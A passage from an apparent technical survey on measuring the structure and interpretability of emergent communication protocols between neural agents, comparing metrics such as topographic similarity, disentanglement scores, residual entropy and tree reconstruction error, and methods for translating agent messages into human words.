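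Random codes can average above 0 when researchers pair each object with itself, as some do. In these self-pairs, the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages are both 0, so they add agreement whatever the code is. Without self-pairs, the average in the four-object world is 0, because 8 of the 24 ways to assign the four messages score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (2021) gives a formula for the average score of random two-symbol codes when self-pairs are included. With four objects, the average is 0.67 if tied pairs get the average of their ranks, 0.44 if they get the lowest, and 0.86 if they get the highest. The inflation shrinks as the world grows, and with ten colors and ten shapes the average is about 0.06.

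This probably explains a puzzling value in Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*. They illustrate the score with four objects and the messages aa, ab, ba and bb, and report 0.5 for a scrambled code of the same kind as code B. The six pairs of different objects give −0.5, but all 16 ordered pairs, which include each object paired with itself, give exactly 0.5.

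To check whether a score could be due to chance, researchers commonly use a permutation test, as Lazaridou and Hermann's team did in 2018. They shuffle the messages among the objects many times, recompute the score each time, and count how often a shuffled code scores at least as high as the real one. An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because it assumes independent data points, and each object appears in many pairs. Code A fails the permutation test despite its perfect score, because a third of all shuffles also score 1. With a large collection of objects, even a tiny correlation can pass.

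### Results with symbolic and pixel input

The 2018 study by Lazaridou and colleagues used small recurrent networks trained from scratch. In the first of its two experiments, the objects were 463 everyday concepts, which people had described by 573 yes-or-no attributes such as "has a tail". The receiver chose among five candidates. The results on the 363 training concepts were:

| Longest message allowed | Different messages used | Task success | Topographic similarity |
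|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 31 | 92.0% | 0.13 |
| 5 symbols | 293 | 98.2% | 0.16 |
| 10 symbols | 355 | 98.5% | 0.26 |

All three scores were low but significant at the 1% level. Still, the messages had some visible structure. When messages could have up to ten symbols, 32% of the mammals had messages that started with the same two symbols, and 36% of the vehicles shared a different start.

Part of this structure was there before training, since networks with random weights also gave somewhat similar messages to similar objects, even though their receiver did no better than guessing. This happens because a network tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs. An untrained sender is therefore a useful baseline, and a score that only beats shuffled messages does not show that learning to communicate produced the structure.

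In the second experiment, the agents saw only pixels. Each picture showed a single object in one of eight colors and five shapes. The floor color and the object's position also varied. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the messages with a list of four attributes: floor color, object color, shape and location.

| Game | Different messages used | Task success in training | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
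| 20 candidates | 1,068 | 93.7% | 0.13 |
| 2 candidates | 13 | 93.2% | 0.006 |
| 2 candidates, agents see different viewpoints | 8 | 86.0% | 0.07 |
| As above, with colors and shapes balanced | 5 | 90.4% | 0.06 |

Even the 0.006 in the second row was significant at the 1% level. That game had 3,000 training pictures, which make about 4.5 million pairs.

In the last game, the five messages sorted the objects perfectly by color. A person could learn this code in a minute, but it scored only 0.06 because the messages left out three of the four listed attributes.

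### Whose attributes?

Topographic similarity assumes the researcher knows which objects are alike. In the toy world, we compare objects by color and shape. If we instead describe them by the two properties that code B encodes, shape and "match", the red circle and the red square differ in both. Code B then scores 1 and code A scores −0.5. The messages have not changed, so the score measures how well a code fits the researcher's description of the objects. A low score can mean that the agents categorize objects differently from the researcher.

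This may be an advantage for attributes that people find natural, since a code that follows "color" and "shape" is presumably easier for people than one that follows "match". The difficulty is greater with photographs, which may have no list of attributes. Researchers then often use a separately trained image network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare pictures by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Yao and colleagues did this with a network called ResNet-18. The measure then depends on which pictures the network gives similar embeddings, and a person may not notice the same similarities.

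*Emergent Communication* (2022) scored codes for photographs using embeddings from a larger network, ResNet-50, then rescored the codes for celebrity faces using labeled facial attributes. Neither version showed a clear trend across the training methods the study compared, which suggests that the score misses the structure of codes in image games. The codes may also have had little structure of this kind.

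### What the score leaves out

A code can score well on topographic similarity while omitting important information. Suppose a sender uses aa for anything red and bb for anything blue, whatever its shape. This code scores 0.5, far above code B, although its messages don't distinguish a circle from a square. Ren and colleagues warn that topographic similarity cannot separate compositional codes from highly ambiguous ones, so the score needs to be read alongside task success.

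The score can also be low for a code with perfectly regular rules. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that synonyms and free word order both reduce it, since they give similar meanings dissimilar messages. A speaker who alternates between "start" and "begin" is still using a compositional language. According to the thesis, high-scoring languages are likely to be compositional, but the score wrongly counts some ordinary variation as a lack of structure. This seems right except for ambiguous codes, so a score well above a suitable baseline is better evidence for structure than a low score is against it.

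Yao and colleagues go further and call the score too rigid, because it ignores three things that shape meaning in human languages:

- Argument structure, or who does what to whom. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events.
- Context. A big mouse is smaller than a small elephant, so "big" does not name a fixed attribute.
- Morphology, or the forms that words take. "Walked" marks the past with an ending, while "went" expresses the verb and the past together.

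Some of these gaps can be narrowed. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) proposes a variant of the score for codes in which one symbol expresses two attributes, as the "-o" in Spanish "hablo" marks both person and tense. The variant merges two attributes into one, computes the score, repeats this for every pair of attributes, and keeps the highest result.

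Yao and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts anything outside the game. They trained language models on messages from the 200 snapshots and then on a small amount of Romanian or Hebrew text. Topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.030 with performance in Romanian and 0.003 in Hebrew, compared with 0.672 and 0.737 for task success on new images. This is evidence against the score as a general measure of language quality, but weaker evidence about readability. People could easily read a code that combines colors and shapes freely, but as Yao and colleagues point out, such a code would score perfectly and teach a language model almost nothing, because every combination would be equally likely, leaving no pattern to predict.

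Topographic similarity is also limited because it gives one number for a whole code. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) used an algorithm to extract recurring pieces of messages and their meanings from many emergent codes, and found no obvious correlation between topographic similarity and how many attributes a typical piece expressed. A code with a score of 0.4 might have clear words for color and none for shape, or it might mark both unreliably. Someone learning the code would need to know which, and finding out requires examining the symbols and positions one at a time.

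## Does each part of a message have its own meaning?

Several scores measure a code piece by piece. They differ in what counts as a piece (a symbol, a position or a group of positions) and in their assumptions about how pieces combine. These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of codes A, B and C.

### One symbol for each value

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced context independence. The score is high when every concept, such as red or circle, has a symbol of its own that keeps its meaning wherever it appears:

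CI = (1/n) Σ p(v | c) · p(c | v)

The sum runs over the n concepts. For each concept c, v is the symbol with the highest p(c | v), which is the probability that v stands for c when the sender uses it. The other term, p(v | c), is the probability that the sender uses v to express c. The product of the two is 1 only if v always means c and the sender always uses v to express c.

Researchers see whole messages and whole objects, so they don't know in advance which symbol goes with which concept. Bogin and colleagues estimate this with IBM Model 1, an early machine-translation method for matching words in two languages. It first assumes that every symbol in a message is equally likely to express every concept in the object, then repeatedly shifts weight toward the pairings that best explain all the messages together. It ignores word order.

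Code C, which has one word each for red, blue, circle and square, scores 1. Code A scores 0.5 if the matching runs until it settles. In code A the symbol a always appears for red things, but it also appears for circles, so p(a | red) is 1 but p(red | a) is 0.5. Code B scores 0.31.

Bogin and colleagues applied the score to small networks in a 5x5 grid world, where a speaker told a listener how many blocks of which color to collect. One speaker's code for five colors and three numbers was close to a word list. The symbol 7 stood for yellow, 2 for red, 4 for maroon, 5 for gray and 8 for blue, while 6 stood for one, 0 for two and 3 for three. The color came first, so the usual message for one yellow block was 7 6.

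This code scored 0.74. Twelve of the 15 most common messages follow the rule. The other three (8 alone for two blue blocks, 9 for three blue blocks and 1 for three gray blocks) are exceptions that a learner would have to memorize, like irregular verbs. The symbol 8 always means blue, but some messages about blue blocks don't use it, so p(c | v) is high for that pair and p(v | c) is lower.

Most of the codes Bogin and colleagues tested scored much lower. In a referential game with eight colors and five shapes, agents trained by a standard method got 91% of rounds right with a context independence of 0.03, about the same as a speaker sending random symbols in the grid world. The agents with the highest context independence reached 0.40, with 99% task success. A fully holistic code, with a fixed but arbitrary message for every task, still scored between 0.09 and 0.17, so a small positive value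 is weak evidence of separate words. They also warn against comparing scores across different vocabulary sizes or numbers of concepts. Symbols that stand for nothing don't lower the score, although a person reading the code would still have to work out which symbols to ignore.

### Positions and counts

Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two scores that build on earlier work about "disentangled" representations, in which each part of a network's internal code tracks one property of the input. Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message carries one attribute:

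posdis = (1/L) Σ [ I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂) ] / H(s)

The sum runs over the L positions of a message, and s is the symbol at a given position. I is the mutual information between that symbol and an attribute. The symbol is most informative about attribute a₁ and second most informative about a₂. H(s) is the entropy of the symbol, which measures how much it varies. For example, it is 1 bit if only two symbols occur and they are equally common. A position scores 1 if all of its variation reflects a single attribute, and 0 if its symbol is equally informative about a₁ and a₂ or uninformative about every attribute.

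Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces positions with symbols. For each symbol in the vocabulary, it takes n, the number of times the symbol occurs in a message, and measures how far that count carries one attribute:

bosdis = (1/V) Σ [ I(n; a₁) − I(n; a₂) ] / H(n)

V is the number of symbols. The order of the symbols makes no difference to this score.

In code A, the first symbol carries one bit about color and none about shape, so its position scores 1. The second carries one bit about shape and none about color, so its position also scores 1, and positional disentanglement is 1. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the number of times each symbol appears. The message for the red circle has two a's, the messages for the red square and the blue circle have one each, and the message for the blue square has none. This count carries half a bit about color and half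 a bit about shape, so the difference is 0. The same is true of b, so bag-of-symbols disentanglement is 0.

In code B, the first position gives the shape and scores 1. The second shows whether color and shape match, which by itself carries no information about either, so it scores 0, and the average is 0.5. The red circle's message has two a's, the red square's has none, and the two blue shapes' messages have one each. A count of one means blue, and zero or two means red, so the count carries one bit about color. It also carries half a bit about shape, and its entropy is 1.5 bits, so the score is (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33.

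In code C, the symbol a occurs once in every message for a red object and in no other message. The other three symbols are just as consistent, so the bag-of-symbols score is 1. But each of the four messages starts with a different symbol, so the first position identifies the whole object. It carries one bit about color and one bit about shape. The difference is 0, so the first position scores 0, and the second position also scores 0.

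| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The two scores rank the codes in opposite orders. Neither is wrong, because position matters in code A but not in code C, and a person has to know whether it matters to read either code.

Chaabouni and colleagues give a similar example with 16 objects. Two of their hand-made languages each have a topographic similarity of 0.75, but one scores 0.79 on positional disentanglement and 0.13 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, while the other scores 0.43 and 1. Across the codes from all their successful training runs, the rank correlation was 0.31 between the two disentanglement scores and only 0.08 between positional disentanglement and topographic similarity.

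A language can get a perfect score even if a reader needs more than one symbol to identify an attribute. In another of their hand-made languages, the first two symbols together give, for example, one of four colors, and the third gives the shape. Positional disentanglement is still 1, because each position deals with only one attribute. A language can also get a perfect score when its messages leave out an attribute. The color-only code, with aa for anything red and bb for anything blue, scores 1 on both measures because the formulas contain no penalty for never mentioning shape.

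Trained agents rarely score near 1. Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one code with a positional score of 0.70, about the highest they saw in that setting. The objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and the messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The third symbol carried 4.44 of a possible 4.61 nats of information about the first attribute and almost none about the second. The second symbol mostly carried the second attribute, and the first symbol carried some of both.

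To see how the receiver used these positions, they fed it altered messages. They kept one symbol in place and shuffled the others across messages:

- With only the third symbol intact, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time.
- With only the second symbol intact, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time.
- With only the first symbol intact, it got almost nothing right.

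The first symbol carries information, although it looks like noise. Shuffling it and leaving the other two alone reduced the receiver's accuracy in naming both attributes from over 99% to 61%. The second position used 96 different symbols for 100 values and the third used 98, so some symbols stood for more than one value, and the first symbol distinguished between those values. A person could learn most of this code as two lists of words, but would need a table of combinations for the rest.

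### Dividing a message among attributes

Positional disentanglement looks at one position at a time. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, let an attribute occupy several positions. Their score, residual entropy, measures how much uncertainty about each attribute remains after reading only the positions assigned to it:

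re = min over p of (1/n) Σ H(C | z[p]) / H(C)

C is an attribute, n is the number of attributes, and z[p] is the part of the message that a division p of the positions gives to C. H(C | z[p]) is the uncertainty about C left after reading that part. The researcher tries the possible divisions and keeps the one with the lowest score. A score of 0 means that every attribute has its own set of positions, and 1 means that no division helps. Papers differ on whether a compositional code scores high or low. Kharitonov and Baroni write that a naïvely compositional code "will maximize" this measure, although on the original scale such a code gets the minimum.

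Code A scores 0 because each attribute has its own position. Code B scores 0.5, whether we assign the first position to shape and leave color unknown or assign both positions to color and leave shape unknown.

Code C also scores 0, which is surprising for a code in which position means nothing. Either symbol alone identifies the object, so if we assign the first position to color and the second to shape, both attributes are fully determined. For the same reason, a holistic code that names the four objects ww, xx, yy and zz scores a perfect 0. Residual entropy measures whether the positions assigned to an attribute are enough to determine it, but not whether they encode only that attribute.

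In Resnick and colleagues' experiments, this loophole hardly matters. The objects had six attributes with ten values each, and the messages were strings of 19 to 25 binary symbols. A code with separate positions for each attribute needs four binary symbols per attribute, or 24 in all. A holistic name for one of the million objects takes at least 20 symbols, so a message has no room to repeat it. Their networks reached a residual entropy of 0 with 24 symbols. Experiments with a larger vocabulary or longer messages would need to check for repeated names. Longer messages also make the search slow, because there are about 4.7 × 10^18 ways to divide 24 positions among six attributes.

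### Rebuilding messages from parts

The scores so far build in one way of combining parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, leaves this choice to the researcher. His tree reconstruction error measures how closely an explicitly compositional code can imitate the agents' code. For objects with a color and a shape, it works like this:

1. Choose a distance δ between messages and a rule ∗ for combining two parts into one message.
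2. Give every value an unknown part, such as η(red) or η(circle).
3. Search for the parts that, once combined by the rule, come closest to the agents' actual messages.
4. Report the average distance that remains.

TRE = min over η of (1/n) Σ δ( message(x), η(color of x) ∗ η(shape of x) )

The sum runs over the n objects. An error of 0 means that the rule and a list of parts reproduce every message exactly. For objects with more structure, such as a pair of objects that each have two attributes, the rule combines the parts in a tree, which explains the name.

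For messages made of symbols, Andreas represents each position by a row of numbers, one for each symbol in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the symbol that appears and 0 elsewhere. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so one wrong symbol adds 2. The combining rule can move the contents of the parts to different positions and add them, but it can't turn one symbol into another.

Under this rule, code A has an error of 0. Code B has an error of 1 because no sum of a color part and a shape part can produce a symbol that depends on whether they match, so the best imitation gets the second symbol wrong in half the messages. Code C has an error of 2, or one wrong symbol per message, because its part for red would have to put an a in the first position for a circle and in the second position for a square. If we compare only how many times each symbol occurs, code C's error drops to 0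 and code B's stays at 1. Code A's error is still 0, but only because ab and ba now count as the same message.

A researcher can't report a tree reconstruction error without stating the rule for combining the parts. Andreas shows that if the rule is completely free and every object has its own description, some rule always brings the error to 0. This holds even for a list of arbitrary names, because the rule can be a lookup table from descriptions to names. The flexibility is useful when a researcher has a specific hypothesis about how the code works, but it is a risk when the researcher looks for a rule after seeing the messages.

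Low error can also come from a code that hardly communicates. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents to describe two objects at once and found that codes with low error tended to earn less reward (the correlation between error and reward was 0.57). Many of these codes were trivial, including some that sent the same message whatever the speaker saw. Such a code is easy to imitate because one part can supply the whole message while the others are empty.

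Andreas also compared the measure with human judgment, though for English phrases and not for agents' codes. People had rated how far the meaning of a two-word phrase follows from its words, with "graduate student" high and "gravy train" low. Andreas computed the error for a model's learned numerical representations of such phrases. Phrases with the lowest error included "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg". The error's correlation with the ratings was −0.34, which is in the expected direction but modest. The comparison also concerns which phrases people find regular, which is easier to judge than whether they can read an unfamiliar code.

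These are all the scores for the toy codes:

| Score | Best value | Assumed way of combining parts | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context independence | 1 | One symbol per value, in any order | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | Each position deals with one attribute | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | Each symbol's count deals with one attribute | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
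| Residual entropy | 0 | Each attribute has its own positions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tree reconstruction error | 0 | Parts add up, position by position | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Code B never has the best value, but it does better than code A or code C on some rows. As with topographic similarity, the results depend on how we describe the objects. If the attributes were shape and "match", code B's positional disentanglement would be 1 and code A's would drop to 0.5.

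### Units longer than one symbol

English readers don't look for meaning in single letters, and an agent's code may also have words that are several symbols long. Boldt and Mortensen's algorithm in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* searches for such units. A morpheme is the smallest piece of language that has a meaning, such as "walk" or "-ed". The algorithm, CSAR, starts from a collection of messages and a list of the meanings that go with each one:

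1. List every run of neighboring symbols in the messages and every combination of the listed meanings.
2. For each run and each meaning that occur together, compute the mutual information between the presence of one and the presence of the other.
3. Add the strongest pair to the dictionary.
4. Delete the run and its meaning wherever they occur together.
5. Repeat with what remains, without letting any pair become stronger than it was before.

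On code C the algorithm finds the four words right away, because a and red share a full bit. On code A it fails, because a appears in three of the four messages and shares only 0.31 bits with red, while the complete message aa shares 0.81 bits with "red circle". The algorithm would therefore list four whole messages, as if the code were holistic. Marking the start and end of every message would solve this, because "a at the start" shares a full bit with red and "a at the end" shares one with circle.

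Boldt and Mortensen list a few symbol sequences and their meanings from a signaling game in which the agents saw pixels and had to convey descriptions such as "not blue". The symbol 32 means "circle", 7 7 means "not blue", 3 6 means "not gray" and 4 5 means "not yellow". Two longer sequences, 3 12 3 and 6 12 6 12, mean "blue or yellow" and "green or yellow".

These entries give a reader more information than a score would. "Circle" has its own symbol, but "not gray" and "not blue" share no symbol for "not", so a learner would have to memorize them as separate words. Symbol 12 occurs in both entries with "or", but two examples are too few to conclude that it means "or".

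No one has a correct dictionary for an emergent protocol, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages whose dictionaries they had written. The algorithm recovered these dictionaries much better than word-matching methods from machine translation, including IBM Model 1. Most of its wrong entries had one symbol or one meaning too many or too few. It did worse with small collections of messages, with words that shared symbols, and with forms that expressed several meanings at once. The last two are likely in emergent protocols. On English image captions, it matched "stop sign" with a stop sign, and "skier" with a person and skis.

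The method still depends on the researcher's list of meanings. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by studying only the messages. It uses grammar induction, which infers a grammar from a collection of sentences. One program groups each message's symbols into nested phrases. Another labels the phrases, then merges labels as long as this shortens the total description of the grammar and the messages. If messages share structure, a short grammar can describe many of them.

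They first checked the method on artificial languages with a known grammar. One of their two grouping programs found all the word classes, and the other found only half of them in the most complex language. They then trained small recurrent networks to play a referential game with pictures of objects that differed in shape, color, size and location. The agents chose the right picture out of four in 95% to 100% of test rounds. With messages of up to five symbols, the grammars showed no interesting structure. With up to ten symbols, the messages were significantly more structured than random ones, but far less structured than even simple human sentences.

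The result doesn't rule out clear words in short messages. Code C would hardly need a grammar, since any color word can go with any shape word in either order. Even a good grammar doesn't give the meanings of phrases, so a reader would still need a dictionary. But the codes had too many messages to learn one by one. With ten symbols and the largest vocabulary, the senders produced about 9,000 to 10,600 different messages for 40,000 pictures.

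### Several scores for the same code

Because no single score covers every kind of code, some recent studies report several. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, short for "composition through decomposition", trained agents in two steps. In the first, the sender saw several targets that had one concept in common, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and learned a symbol for it from a fixed codebook. In the second, it described new objects by combining these symbols. The table shows task success and four of the scores after both steps, averaged over five training runs:

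| Objects | Task success | Positional | Bag of symbols | Context independence | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of colored shapes | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Pictures of two digits | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| QR codes | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

They also report concept best matching, which pairs symbols with human words and belongs with automatic translation.

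The code in the first row scores perfectly or almost perfectly on three measures but very low on positional disentanglement. The sender picks the codebook symbols that best fit the target and sends them as an unordered set, so the code is a larger version of code C. A paper that reported only the positional score would have described a very readable code as having no structure.

The disagreement on the digits is less obvious, with scores of 0.93 for context independence and 0.26 for the bag of symbols. This is probably because both digits take the same ten values. If a symbol means "there is a 3 in the picture", its count gives equal information about the left and right digits, and the formula subtracts one amount of information from the other. The low score would then come from treating the two digits as separate attributes, and a person could still learn the ten symbols easily.

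The QR codes contain the same kind of information as the lists of five attributes, but the visible parts of each picture don't correspond to the attributes. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, or 98% without the first training step, using a code in which no symbol had a stable meaning. Their adjusted mutual information, which measures how well whole messages correspond to whole descriptions, corrected for chance, was still 0.96. A list of arbitrary names can also score very high on this measure, so a high score is evidence that the messages are distinct, but not that anyone could work out the meaning of a new one.

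The agents needed a lot of help to get the high scores in the other rows. Carmeli and colleagues set the size of the vocabulary to the number of concepts in the data and the length of a message to the number of concepts in a description. They also trained the agents on those concepts one at a time in a first step. Without this step, agents that described lists of five attributes had a task success of 0.25 and a context independence of 0.03. When the first step used one target instead of two, task success in that step fell only slightly, but the scores for the code's structure dropped almost to the level of random messages.

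## Can software translate the messages into human words?

Several research groups have built software that tries to give the meaning of individual messages, which a score for a code's structure does not do. Depending on the tool, the output is a phrase for each message, a dictionary of symbols, a set of rules, an English sentence or a picture. All of the tools use knowledge from outside the code, such as a list of human phrases or a model trained on English text, so it can be hard to tell how much of the output comes from the message.

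### Phrases that lead to the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, worked with agents whose messages were lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols. "Neuralese" is their name for such a code. Translation software normally learns from the same sentences in two languages, but no one speaks both neuralese and English. Pairing a message with whatever people say in the same situation is also risky, because people may choose to mention something else. The researchers' solution was to treat a message and a phrase as equivalent if a listener would form the same belief about the speaker's situation from either. The procedure is:

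1. Record the agents playing a game, and record how people use words in the same situations.
2. Fit a model that gives the probability of each agent message in each situation, and another that does the same for human phrases.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities around. The result, β(x | z), is the probability that the speaker is in situation x, given the message z and what the listener can see.
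4. For each message z, choose the phrase z′ with the smallest average divergence:

q(z, z′) = average of Σ β(x | z) · log [ β(x | z) / β(x | z′) ]

The sum runs over the speaker's possible situations, and the average covers the contexts in which z and z′ occur.

In code A, the message aa always means the red circle. The phrase "red circle" leads to the same belief, so its divergence is 0. The phrase "red" leaves two objects equally likely, so its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If people say "not sure" equally often whatever they see, that phrase leaves all four objects equally likely, and its divergence is ln 4, or 1.39. A method that chose the phrase people use most often when they see a red circle might well pick "not sure".

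A translator optimized only for task success, and not for matching the listener's beliefs, can mislead the people who read its output. Andreas and colleagues give an example with three shapes and a language whose only words are "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. Translating "hexagon" as "many" is true, but the listener may pull the wrong lever. Translating it as "few" always leads the listener to the right lever, but only by giving it a false belief about the number of sides.

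"Translating Neuralese" proves a limit on how much reward a rational listener loses when a message is replaced by a translation that produces similar beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence between the two sets of beliefs is at most D, the expected loss is at most √(2D). The guarantee is useful only for close translations. The expected loss is at most 0.2 when D is 0.02, but when D reaches 0.5 the bound is 1, which is the full range of rewards.

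To test the translations, Andreas and colleagues had a listener choose between two colors, two photographs of birds, or two situations in a driving game, where guessing would give 0.50. These are the shares of correct choices:

| Game | Agent to agent | Human words to simulated person | Agent message to simulated person, most common phrase | Agent message to simulated person, matched belief | Human words to agent, matched belief |
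|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

In the color game, translated messages worked slightly better than people's own descriptions, perhaps because the agents had found a more effective way to tell colors apart. The best translations of one message were "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and those of another were "olive", "puke" and "pea".

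The "simulated person" is a simple model fitted to human descriptions. It agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time for colors and 77% for birds and driving, so 0.86 is only a rough estimate of what people would achieve. The driving results are also weak. When the researchers replayed recorded human games against an agent and translated the human's messages for it, the cars completed the task 67% of the time, compared with 64% when translations were chosen at random and 71% when two agents played together.

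This method finds a phrase for each whole message, regardless of how the message is built. It would translate code A, code B and a code that names the four objects w, x, y and z equally well.

### A dictionary of symbols

To understand new messages, a reader needs to know what their parts mean. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) pairs each symbol with at most one human concept. It counts how often each symbol appears in messages about each concept, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total count. For each message, it also takes the number of symbols or the number of concepts, whichever is larger, and adds these numbers up over all messages. The score is the pairing's total count divided by this sum.

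For codes A and C, counting a repeated symbol once per message, the counts are:

| Code and symbol | red | blue | circle | square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code C: a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code C: b | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Code C: c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Code C: d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Code A: a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Code A: b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In code C, the best pairing is a with red, b with blue, c with circle and d with square. Its total is 8 and the divisor is 4 × 2 = 8, so the score is 1 and the dictionary is correct.

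Code A has two symbols for four concepts, so the best total is 4 and the score is 0.5. Four pairings reach this total. One of them pairs a with red and b with blue, so a reader who used it would read ab, the message for the red square, as "red blue". Code B and the code with the names w, x, y and z also score 0.5. In a world of ten colors and ten shapes, the arbitrary names would score 0.1, while code A would still score only 0.5 even though it is perfectly regular.

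Counting "a in first place" and "a in second place" as different symbols fixes this. Code A then scores 1 and its dictionary is correct. Code B's score rises to 0.75 even though two of its four dictionary entries are meaningless, because a symbol unrelated to color still appears with red half the time and with blue the other half. Researchers therefore have to compare the score with that of an uninformative code.

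Carmeli and colleagues tested the method on small networks trained from scratch. The sender saw several targets that shared one or more properties, such as all the red triangles, and the receiver had to decide for each candidate whether it was a target. The objects had five attributes with ten values each, which makes 50 concepts. The researchers compared a standard channel, where each symbol is a choice from a list, with a "quantized" one, where each symbol is a string of binary digits:

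| Properties to convey | Channel | Task success | Matching score | Concepts without a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | standard | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| One | quantized | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Up to four | standard | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Up to four | quantized | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |

In the first row, the agents used only 18 symbols for the 50 concepts and still succeeded 86% of the time. Many symbols had to stand for several concepts. The receiver could usually use the candidates to work out which one was meant, but a person with only the dictionary could not.

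The output also shows where the dictionary fails by distinguishing symbols with several meanings, symbols with no concept of their own, and concepts with no symbol. But the method requires a correct description of every object in human concepts.

### Rules about positions

The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) groups messages by the value of one attribute, such as all messages about red objects, and notes which positions always hold the same symbol within a group. It also records combinations of positions that vary together. Finally, it discards positions that hold the same symbol in every message, because they can't distinguish one value from another.

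This algorithm handles code A easily, since every message about a red object starts with a. It fails on code C, because the messages for red objects are ac and da, which differ in both positions. In code B, it finds that the first position gives the shape, but it finds the rule for the second only if the researcher has listed "match" as a property. The algorithm allows such derived properties, which the paper calls hyperattributes.

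In the first test, pictures showed two shapes in one of four spatial relationships. In one condition, all the agents' messages followed the pattern 13 12 X 10 10 10 10 10 Y Z, so only three of the ten positions varied. When one shape was a filled square and the other a filled circle, X, Y and Z were all 10. The message therefore showed that both shapes were filled, but not which was which, and the researchers would have missed this without a hyperattribute for "both filled". None of the rules included the spatial relationship, which suggests the agents left it out, although the algorithm could also miss information that no fixed position carries.

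The agents that produced these rules picked the right picture only 23.5% of the time. In a second test, with cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects, the agents succeeded in about 95% of rounds. The algorithm found 12 to 25 rules for each sender, but at least one sender had long strings that each stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". A reader would have to memorize these strings one by one.

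### English sentences without paired examples

Photographs rarely come with a complete list of attributes, but many have captions. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, adapted a technique for translating between human languages without any paired sentences:

1. Pretrain a model on a large amount of English text.
2. Continue training it on the agents' messages, so that it represents both languages in the same internal space.
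3. Train it to restore sentences that have been damaged, and to recover a message from its own English translation (back-translation).

The agents sent six-symbol messages, using a vocabulary of 64 symbols, about photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with five English captions per image. The translator had the captions as examples of English, but no information about which caption went with which message.

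In the four versions of the game, the other candidates were random images, images from the target's category (other giraffes if the target was a giraffe), images from the same broad group (a cow), or images from different categories that might still share objects. The table includes messages from untrained agents and two comparisons with human language. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human caption, on a scale from 0 to 100. Levy and colleagues used the best match among the five captions. The CLIP score is a network's rating of how well a text fits an image.

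| Messages | Task success, ten candidates | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Same broad group | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Random images | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Different categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions, for calibration | – | 5.65 | – |
| Original English captions | – | – | 0.29 |

The trained agents' messages clearly contain information the translator can use, but the best CLIP score is less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of real captions. The comparison with Chinese shows that the system can produce fluent English that matches the reference captions poorly, so fluency is no evidence of accuracy. It does not show that the agents' code is easier to translate than Chinese, because the translator had far fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

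Levy and colleagues found that the translations often named the main objects and then added unrelated details. One ended with "and a mouse" although the picture contained no mouse. The researchers suspect that the model had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length.

Levy and colleagues also compared the translations of codes from separate training runs and found that the scores for the same test images were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that each run produces its own code. The scores for single images may also be very noisy, because an image with a commonplace caption should be easier to match whatever the code, which would produce some correlation even between different codes.

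Codes that scored higher on positional or bag-of-symbols disentanglement tended to get lower translation scores. Levy and colleagues suggest that such codes carry more detail and are therefore harder to translate. Captions may also leave out the attributes that the symbols express.

### Pictures instead of sentences

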